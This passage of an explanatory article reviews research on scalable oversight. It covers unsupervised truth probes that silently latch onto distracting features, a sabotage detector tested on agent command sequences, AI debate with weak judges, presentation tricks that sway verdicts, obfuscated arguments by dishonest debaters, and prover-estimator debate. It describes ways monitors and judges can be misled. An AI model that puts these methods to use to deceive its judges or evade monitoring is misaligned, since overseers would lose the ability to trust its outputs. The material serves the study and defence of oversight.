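### Unbalanced data and questions with no answer

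Canavan and colleagues also tested data in which one answer is much more common than the other. On maths, training only on correct solutions hurt CCS, but training only on incorrect ones did not. They then tried a more realistic case, using sequences of ten computer commands. Most came from an AI agent doing an ordinary task, and the rest from an agent that downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware. A supervisor looking for rare sabotage would have mostly safe examples, so the researchers made the training data 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

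When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. This method trains only on number comparisons, so a lack of malicious examples can't affect it.

The unsupervised methods did poorly here even on balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026), a summary of the same work, attributes this partly to salient features such as answer length. The dataset also has an accidental shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore get some answers right by recognising the weaker model's style, without detecting anything malicious.

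The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the opinions a score near the middle. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the maths:

$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\frac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\frac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\frac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\frac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

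Here *G* is the set of scores on maths, *P* is the set of scores on political claims, and μ is the average of each set. A simplified example shows how the measure distinguishes three kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Correct maths | Wrong maths | Liberal claims | Conservative claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident only about maths | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Treats opinions as facts | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 50% |
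| Separates maths from politics | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |

Every method that lacked correct labels for the task scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths alone. CCS mainly separated maths from politics. Bootstrapping was good at maths but marked all the liberal answers as correct. A probe trained with full labels did well, so the model's activations contained the distinction that the other methods missed.

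### Two remedies that help in part

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that truth would be among several salient features. They added up the scores of 128 or 256 random directions or PCA components. In one version, they added probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the group so far on at least half the examples.

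The result on LIAR was encouraging because the PCA ensembles followed factual correctness more than political leaning. But the voting procedure does not favour truth over a distracting feature that many of the probes respond to. If most of the probes respond partly to toxicity, the ensemble will too, which may be why the same approach failed on the online comments.

The second remedy was to mix in labels from the easy task. One version trained a single probe on the CCS loss and the number comparisons together. Another weighted each probe in an ensemble according to its AUROC on the number comparisons, so that a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counted about 55 times as much as one that performed at chance.

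These labels can rule out features unrelated to truth, but they are less useful against a direction that mixes truth with something else. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so a probe that responds to both truth and leaning could do very well on them and still make errors on LIAR. Adding an unsupervised method can also make results worse. When nearly all the command sequences were safe, none of the mixed methods exceeded 0.75, whereas the easy labels alone reached 0.87 with the larger model.

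Canavan and colleagues conclude that neither remedy is reliable, but their tests have limits. They tested no methods that fine-tune the model, so the results don't directly show how well ICM followed by fine-tuning would work. Some of their datasets are artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics, whose questions differ so much that a method can easily separate them by source. They also didn't test richer consistency rules, which might exclude some of the distractions.

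### Can the prompt or better normalisation point to the right feature?

Naming the intended feature in the prompt might help a consistency method find it. ICM's failure on poems about the sun is weak evidence against this idea, because Wen and colleagues kept their real criterion out of the prompt. LIAR is a fairer test because its prompt explicitly specified factual correctness, and most methods' answers still followed political leaning.

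Prompt wording does affect accuracy, however. Farquhar and colleagues found that Chinchilla's results on common misconceptions improved when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test with Mistral-7B. CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt, 73% with the instructions, and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. A supervised probe got 81% with all three prompts, so the activations contained about as much usable information each time, and the wording mostly changed how easily CCS could find it. But finding out which prompt works best requires some correct answers.

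Better normalisation could instead remove the distracting feature before the search begins. Laurito and colleagues average the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair. This largely cancels out the answer but keeps a word that appears in both halves, so the prompts form a Banana cluster and a Shed cluster, which they normalise separately. In the Banana cluster, every "positive" statement has +1 on the combined feature, so subtracting their average leaves zero. The truth signal remains because it varies from one review to the next.

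| Mistral-7B test | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Factual claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 81% |

Cluster normalisation substantially improves results on the first two tests. But when Canavan and colleagues tried it on maths problems with a professor's opinion added, it made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA. One likely reason is that Alice always uses one of two words, which form neat clusters, while the professor gives a different number each time, which the model has to compare with both solutions to tell which one he supports. If so, cluster normalisation works best on distractions that a person could easily find and delete.

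Schouten and Bloem propose a different correction. They measure how consistent a direction is relative to its variance, to offset the confidence term's pull towards high-variance directions. This gives results similar to CCS without depending on random starting weights. The correction should help against features that vary a lot without flipping within a pair. But the combination of "Banana" and "positive" flips perfectly, so it would also score well on this measure.

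### Why the failure is silent

The only score CCS has is its loss, which doesn't rise when the probe has found the wrong feature. The loss may even fall, because a more salient feature lets the probe give more confident answers. The probe's labels are also consistent, so the checks for contradictions described earlier may not reveal a problem.

A user can spot some warning signs without knowing the correct answers. In the random-word experiment, CCS found different features from different starting weights, so a user who reran it would notice the disagreement. Schouten and Bloem's method can also show that a dataset contains more than one feature that flips within pairs, although it can't identify which one is truth. Neither sign is dependable. When Alice stated her opinion explicitly, the CCS probes no longer split into two groups, so agreement between runs would have been falsely reassuring.

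A few known answers can help the supervisor detect a distracting feature if it is unrelated to truth. Suppose the supervisor checks twenty of the 1,000 maths solutions at random. A method that is 90% accurate will get at least fifteen right about 99% of the time. A method that has found an unrelated feature will do so only about 4% of the time, even if the supervisor picks the better of its two possible directions. But suppose the method has learned to recognise neat presentation, and 85% of neat solutions are correct. It would get about seventeen right, compared with eighteen for the 90% accurate method. That difference is too small for the supervisor to tell the two methods apart, and the one that recognises neatness would fail on solutions that were neat but wrong.

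Good results on standard benchmarks don't show that a method avoids this problem, because those benchmarks often lack such distractions. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody would have correct labels for such cases, so a faulty detector could go unnoticed until it failed catastrophically. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to draw out superhuman knowledge, despite the methods' high scores under ideal conditions. A commenter on their post suggests a more demanding test, in which a method should solve most of the problem across a range of stress tests, including new ones built by other people, without exploiting differences between the tests and real use.

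## When does a weak judge reach the right verdict, and what misleads it?

A judge may catch errors that a consistency method can't detect, but only if the debate leads the judge to the right verdict. In experiments so far, debate has helped weak judges most when it gave them something they lacked, such as a quotation from a text they couldn't see or a mistake they could confirm for themselves. It has helped less when the judge already held a view or took the debaters' word without checking. Nearly all these experiments used existing models as debaters, without training them on the judge's verdicts.

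### Early results with hidden and visible evidence

When Khan and colleagues held three-round debates about stories that only the debaters could read, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%. Software checked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. Human judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with a consultant, and AI judges were 22 points more accurate. An AI judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between AI judges with no help and those with the full text.

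They also generated several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model found most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate in debate but less accurate with a consultant. Models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive models. That supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when a debater can settle a dispute with a quotation nobody can fake.

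*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including maths, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On the other tasks, its advantage over the judge alone was small or absent.

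In another version, one AI system chose which answer to defend. When it argued alone as a consultant, judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less accurate when the choice was right but much more accurate when it was wrong. The gain is worth the loss if the verdicts are used as training rewards, because rewarding wrong answers reinforces the model's existing mistakes.

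Kenton and colleagues suspect that their AI judges were poorly prepared to judge. Developers mostly tune models to answer questions directly, so weighing two opposing arguments may be an unfamiliar task.

### When a critic helps on problems the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The judge, a weaker model, then rules the solution correct or incorrect. Neither debater has to defend an assigned answer. The study compares debate with open consultancy, which is the same procedure without the critic.

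The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. The last column of the table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy | Judge checks for itself: consultancy → debate |
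|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

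The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes are not. In the three successful pairings, the critic helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which fell by 7.3 to 10 points. The share of correct solutions that the judge rejected hardly changed. If 300 of the 1,000 maths solutions were wrong, a ten-point fall would mean that the judge accepted 30 fewer of them.

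Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says.

The critic can fail the first condition even if it is good at checking. Every debater model was more accurate at checking solutions (76–91%) than at producing them (60–74%). But in the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge could already tell correct solutions from incorrect ones about as well as the critic could, so the critic could not help it.

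To illustrate the second condition, suppose the critic says that a program fails when the input is an empty list. The judge can check this by tracing what the program does with an empty list, or treat the objection as testimony and weigh the critic's disagreement against the proposer's confidence. Adding a critic made the gpt-oss judge much more likely to treat the objection as testimony.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether the failure of just one would make debate useless. Elasky and colleagues also point out that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

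In the successful pairings, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 to within three points of the critic's. The critic was free to give its honest opinion, so the experiment tests whether a judge can use a better-informed adviser, not whether it can resist a deceptive one. If the critic were trying to mislead the judge, the judge's main protection would be its own checking, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

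The size of the gain is also uncertain. With a simpler judge prompt, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because the judge did better under consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as more reliable. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains may be too high as well. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the result on code, since adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap.

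Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. For these tasks, a solution and a single critique work as well as a longer exchange and use less computation. A single objection may be enough when the judge can check it directly, but the halving game for counting primes needs many rounds to reach a claim that the judge can check. Rebuttals may also matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which rewarded debaters according to an AI judge's verdicts, found that letting the first debater reply to its critic helped more when the judge was weaker.

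Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic is better than the judge before using debate on a new kind of task. That requires known correct answers, which are scarce where people most need debate. If the critic is right about 85% of maths solutions and the judge about 75%, and their errors are independent, the critic would fail to outscore the judge more than a quarter of the time in a test on only twenty checked solutions. The second condition is easier to test, because a supervisor can read the judge's reasoning and see whether it did any checking.

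### Judges who already believe something

The judges in these experiments mostly lacked information or ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instead studied judges who started with false beliefs. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed tends to accept other false claims that fit this belief. The study used 100 pairs of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with the false general belief on their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

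The study recruited 507 people across five conditions, and each person judged one case. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy produced no gain.

This is encouraging, but the percentages imply that the debate group had only about 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. With two options, the final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve. It finished about nine points ahead, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. So there is decent evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs, but only weak evidence that it did better than a consultant would have with the same people.

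Judges' confidence was somewhat informative. People who judged debates alone or before a group discussion were right 61.3% of the time. When they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, although a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

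The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows several models' accuracy when the researchers didn't give them any beliefs to adopt.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little information, but an able opponent could still talk them out of a correct answer. People knew much less about the topics, so they had more to learn. The researchers similarly suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when it has to overturn an existing belief.

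AI judges were also told to adopt a false belief. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if given strong reasons. A judge that ignored a good argument may have been following the first instruction.

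The study's title overstates the contrast between people and models. GPT-5.2 improved, and the human judges ended close to chance. Most of the commercial AI judges were also close to the debaters in ability, so the results may not apply to much weaker judges.

### How much presentation can move a verdict

Debate is supposed to favour the side with better evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far presentation alone can shift a verdict, using 68 debates based on four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Four debates served as a baseline. The researchers altered how the true side presented its case in 32 of the others, and how the false side did in the remaining 32.

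The analysis covered the verdicts of 369 people, each of whom read one debate. Changing one side of a debate shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four kinds of change had estimated effects between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the evidence is for the overall effect.

An effect of 8.6 points is large enough that judges who would otherwise choose the true side 55% of the time would do so less than 50% of the time. But the researchers kept only altered debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so the figure isn't the effect of an average change in presentation. They also altered only one side at a time, and the effects might partly cancel out if both debaters used the same methods. On the other hand, the changes weren't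 tailored to individual judges or refined by training, either of which could make them more effective.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two stories where the true side spoke first and the two where it spoke second.

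Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side the researchers had altered. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the manipulation may have protected them, but they identified the altered side after giving their verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may just have been more likely to call it biased.

### Arguing for a belief and arguing for the truth

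The claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie assumes that the debater defending a false answer knows it is false. A debater that believes the false answer may argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the true one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested the effect of belief separately from truth. They used 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each of four models every question five times and treated the model's most common answer as its belief. They kept only questions on which all the models stayed consistent when the wording changed. The models then debated both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

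All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But another model, comparing individual arguments without seeing the debates, rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

A simpler explanation for the persuasive advantage is that the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs. When Haiku judged the same question repeatedly, it chose the same side 78–86% of the time on average, whoever was arguing. Language models share much of their training data, so the judge probably often starts out favouring the side the debater believes. If so, debaters would win more often when arguing for their own beliefs, even if they argued equally well for both sides.

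Under either explanation, if both debaters share a false belief, the false answer would have the persuasive advantage, and the debater assigned the true answer would be arguing against its own view. Khan and colleagues' debaters could check the story, so they usually had good reason to believe the right answer. On questions at the edge of its knowledge, a model may believe the wrong one.

Carro and colleagues also found an effect of speaking order, but in the opposite direction from Liu and colleagues. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in almost every pairing. A common remedy is to have both debaters write at the same time, then run the judge twice, swapping the order of their arguments the second time.

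### What a jury can and can't fix

If single judges are unreliable, several judges might do better. The classic argument is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) describes in its analysis of group decisions. Suppose an odd number *n* of judges each reach the right verdict with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

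$$P_n=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

where *k* is the number of judges who are right.

| Each judge's accuracy | 1 judge | 3 judges | 7 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 71% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 29% | 2% |

A larger jury helps if its members are usually right and hurts if they are usually wrong. If a dishonest debater steers the argument to a claim that most people get wrong, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

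A jury can still leave a dishonest debater with fewer such claims to exploit. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step argument, a single judge got about ten steps wrong. With three judges like that whose errors are independent, the majority would be wrong on only 0.3 steps on average, so about three-quarters of these arguments would contain no exploitable step. But if all three judges make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong on about ten steps.

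According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries may reduce this risk. They also predict that adding judges won't help if the judges share the same biases.

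The same study tested several kinds of panel. A majority vote of human judges was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Most of that improvement came from the debate, because individual judges from the same groups were right about 61% of the time after it. Compared with those individuals, majority voting added only one or two percentage points and confidence-weighted voting about four. Letting people discuss the case made no real difference.

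Discussion helped the AI panels when their members were diverse. It raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven with different models and personas, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Moving from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy in any format, and requiring three copies to reach a consensus reduced it from 49.0% to 44.0%.

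In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. In diverse panels of three, minority judges gave up a right answer 18.7% of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8% of the time.

These panels were artificial, so their accuracy is hard to compare with a real jury's. The researchers gave each judge a true or false belief, and in half the panels most judges held the false one. If the majority always won, accuracy would be near 50% however good the debate was. Diverse panels differed in both models and personas, so either could explain why discussion helped. The researchers didn't test simple voting with diverse AI judges, which would be the most natural version of the proposal.

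How a jury combines its members' views also matters. *RoPoLL* (2026) shows that if the supervisor takes the plain average of AI judges' scores, a single corrupted judge can shift the result without limit. Its alternative, a robust average, tolerates corruption of up to half the jury, but does not protect against a mistake that most judges share.

### Persuasion error compared with salient-feature error

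Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. A persuasion error occurs when a false answer persuades the judge. A salient-feature error occurs when a consistency method sorts answers by a property that stands out more than truth.

| | Persuasion error | Salient-feature error |
|---|---|---|
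| Cause | The judge responds to prior beliefs or presentation, or can't check a claim | The model represents another property more strongly than truth |
| Can an opponent expose it? | Often, if the opponent can point to a flaw that the judge is able to check | Not within the method, which has no opponent |
| Does it show in a measured score? | Not in the win rate, though low confidence or a verdict that changes with speaking order is a warning | Not in the method's own score, though different runs sometimes disagree |
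| Does it grow with model capability? | Yes in consultancy; in debate, stronger debaters have so far made judges more accurate | Unknown |
| Are errors shared across items? | Often, when they come from a general belief or habit of the judge | Yes, because the same property affects the whole dataset |

The win rate doesn't measure the judge's accuracy, because every debate has one winner. If two copies of a model debate 1,000 questions, each copy wins about half, whether the judge is right 90% of the time or 50%. Swapping the order of the arguments is a better test. If the judge picks a different answer after the swap, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Like other consistency checks, this one misses mistakes that the judge makes both times.

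The evidence on capability favours debate over consultancy, but it comes from debaters that were not trained against the judge, and training can also teach a model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Greater capability could help or hurt consistency methods, because a stronger model may represent truth more clearly, but it may also represent more clearly what a typical teacher would accept.

Errors that share a cause are more dangerous than scattered ones because they follow a pattern that a model can learn in later training. For example, a judge who believes supersonic airliners never existed will make related mistakes in many debates about aviation. A supervisor who knows about this belief can choose a different judge for that topic, but with a consistency method, the supervisor may not know which property to look for.

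The judge and the consistency method can also make the same errors. If neat presentation impresses the judge and stands out in the model's activations, both will tend to approve the same wrong solutions.

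## What are obfuscated arguments, and can debate avoid them?

A debate can fail even if the judge would rule correctly on every step. The honest debater has to lead the judge to the flaw in a false argument, but sometimes can't find it. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after changing the rules of debate to deal with evasion and ambiguity. In an obfuscated argument, a few steps out of many are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is.

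### A number that must have factors

A simple illustration of obfuscated arguments uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method finds them quickly on an ordinary computer.

Suppose Bob says that the number has smaller prime factors, and supports this with a proof that the test is reliable. Alice says that it has none. She picks a number *X* and makes two claims, that there is no factor below *X* and that there is none above it. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but he can't tell which. If he could always pick the right half, he would find a factor in about 1,000 rounds of halving. Bob could win the earlier game of counting primes because he knew the true count for each half, but here he would have to guess in every round.

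Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's proof, that it must contain an error she can't locate. If the judge follows one of the arguments down to a single step, that step is always correct in Bob's argument and almost always correct in Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. Bob could explain that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so Alice's failure to find one counts in his favour. They were more worried by the physics puzzles in their experiments with people. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they studied, and the only way to find the flaw was to check every step.

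### Why a few checks don't settle it

If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 37%, even though any one step the judge checks is very probably sound. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the judge would need to be about 99.9% sure of each step. Barnes and Christiano mapped out parts of two honest arguments about the physics puzzles and had about 30 steps in each before they were halfway through. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

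Random checks don't help much either. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, ten random checks find it 1% of the time, and the judge needs 500 checks for a 50% chance of finding it. Checks work far better when a conclusion can survive some wrong steps. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps must be wrong before the conclusion fails, ten checks expose a false conclusion about 65% of the time.

So the judge has to decide how to treat a critic who can't point to a flaw. If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody has found a flaw, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. But if the judge rejects an argument whenever the critic insists that it has a flaw somewhere, a dishonest critic can defeat any long honest argument. The judge needs to know whether the critic could have found a flaw if there had been one. An honest debater may know this from long experience with similar problems but have no way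 to show it to the judge.

Honest arguments can share two features that are common in obfuscated ones: they can be long, and they can differ from the way the debater actually reached its belief. Neither feature is therefore enough to identify an obfuscated argument. For example, an expert who sees an answer by intuition has to replace that intuition with many small steps when explaining it to a layperson, and an error in any step could invalidate the explanation.

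Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem, because Alice can commit to every step in advance without knowing which one is false. Her answers will be consistent, just as answers based on a coherent but false system would be.

### How much debate can still verify

Debaters who can cross-examine each other can settle any question in NEXP if they have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA (Merlin–Arthur), a class much like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. They offer this as an analogy. In practice, it would mean that debate could verify only arguments the debaters could have written out in full, and a developer could check those without a debate by running a checking model over the whole text.

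This would be a serious loss, because a model may think in shortcuts that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers what happens when the version that people can check is much longer than the model's own reasoning. If a model reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full explanation has a million steps. In a two-level debate, Alice writes out her own 1,000 steps, Bob challenges one, and she expands only that one, for a total of 2,000. But this works only if Bob knows which step to challenge. If Alice claims to know answers that neither debater knows, Bob may need all 1,000 steps expanded, which brings the total back to about a million.

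The doubly-efficient protocol from 2023 avoids obfuscation because Alice writes out everything, so it can't offer this saving in the first place.

The same post explores a possible fix, in which Bob tests whether Alice can answer the kind of question she claims to answer. In the factoring case, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the result has any factors. If the copy says it has none, Bob reveals the primes and wins. This requires Bob to produce problems that come with hidden answers and look just like the ones in the debate. For some problems based on cryptographic functions, producing even one with its answer is too hard. A reader also pointed out that the copy could reply "I don't know", and according to the reply to that comment, nobody knew how to make this version work.

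### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to be honest about his uncertainty. The theorem behind it originally contained an error, which three new co-authors found and fixed. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the corrected version:

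1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
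5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim.

In the original debate game, Bob chose which part of Alice's argument to attack. Here Alice chooses which of Bob's estimates to attack, so if neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

The score in each round depends on whether Bob's estimates agree with each other. Let *p* be the probability he gave to a claim before Alice broke it down. A random draw based on his new probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and *v* is 1 if those answers make the claim true and 0 if they don't. Alice then receives

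$$\text{reward}=w\,s\,(v-p)$$

and Bob receives the negative of this. Here *s* is 1 if Alice said that *p* was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. In the last round, *v* is the person's verdict. The weight *w* rises from round to round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

To apply this to RSA-2048, suppose Alice divides the possible factors into ten groups and claims that no group contains a factor. As far as either debater knows, the smaller prime is equally likely to be in any group. Bob says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, but he doesn't know which. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but gives no chance that all ten are true, which agrees with his first estimate that Alice's conclusion is certainly false.

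Alice now has to find something wrong with a probability of 90%. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero over many such numbers. Saying it is too high also averages zero, so she can't profit from a flaw unless she can find it.

If Alice is honest and Bob isn't, she can win by repeatedly picking the estimate that is furthest from the truth. Eventually Bob either switches to an accurate estimate, which contradicts his earlier one, or faces the person's verdict. Later rounds count for more, so Alice's gain at that point outweighs any earlier losses.

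### The arguments that stability excludes

Honest Alice can rely on this only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is stable for a number *ρ* if, when each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε*, however those errors are related.

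Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 400 of 600 studies do, a critic has to overturn 100 of those 400, or a quarter, to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. The table compares this with other arguments. Its last column shows the least doubt that Bob must cast on at least one subclaim to deny the conclusion outright.

| Argument | What would overturn it | *ρ* | Doubt Bob must cast |
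|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps that must all hold | Any one step | 100 | 1% |
| 50 supporting papers out of 99 | Any one of the 50 | 50 | 2% |
| 400 favourable studies out of 600 | 100 of the 400 | 4 | 25% |
| Three lines of evidence, any two of which are enough | Two of the three | 1.5 | 67% |

In the first row, a dishonest Bob can reject a good argument by saying that one of its 100 steps must be wrong, though each is 99% likely to be correct. Alice knows that every step is correct, but each of his estimates is off by only one percentage point, so she earns almost nothing for correcting him. With the drug studies, he would have to give at least one favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong, and she would earn much more by challenging that estimate.

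Stability therefore excludes long arguments in which every step must be correct, such as most mathematical proofs. The protocol still discourages false arguments of this kind, but it also rejects true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this is unavoidable because the protocol can't distinguish between the two. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and use prover-estimator debate for vaguer subclaims.

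Sometimes an honest debater can replace an unstable argument with a stable one. A single solution to a maths problem depends on every step. But if Alice solves the problem in three different ways, any two of which would be convincing, she has the kind of argument in the last row. The judge then has to decide whether the methods are independent, because if they all start from the same misreading of the problem, their agreement is very weak evidence for the answer.

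The theorem also has some demanding conditions:

- **Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims.** A true conclusion doesn't help her if she can support it only with claims that she can't assess.
- **Bob must know roughly what Alice knows.** Geoffrey Irving, one of the protocol's designers, said in the discussion of the 2025 post that a stronger Alice could use arguments Bob couldn't defend against.
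- **Somebody has to find a good Bob.** The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists and needs only modestly more computation than Alice. But it constructs him using the true answers, so nobody can follow the same procedure in practice. Training would have to find him some other way.
- **Each claim must have few subclaims.** The limit on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2³*q*, with 3*q* as the exponent, where *q* is the number of subclaims. This is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

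The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Honesty should earn the highest reward in training, but the verdict in any particular debate may still be wrong.

### Letting Bob pick at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that has simpler rules and removes some of these restrictions. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob can then show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random and continue the debate there. At the end, a person checks the remaining claim.

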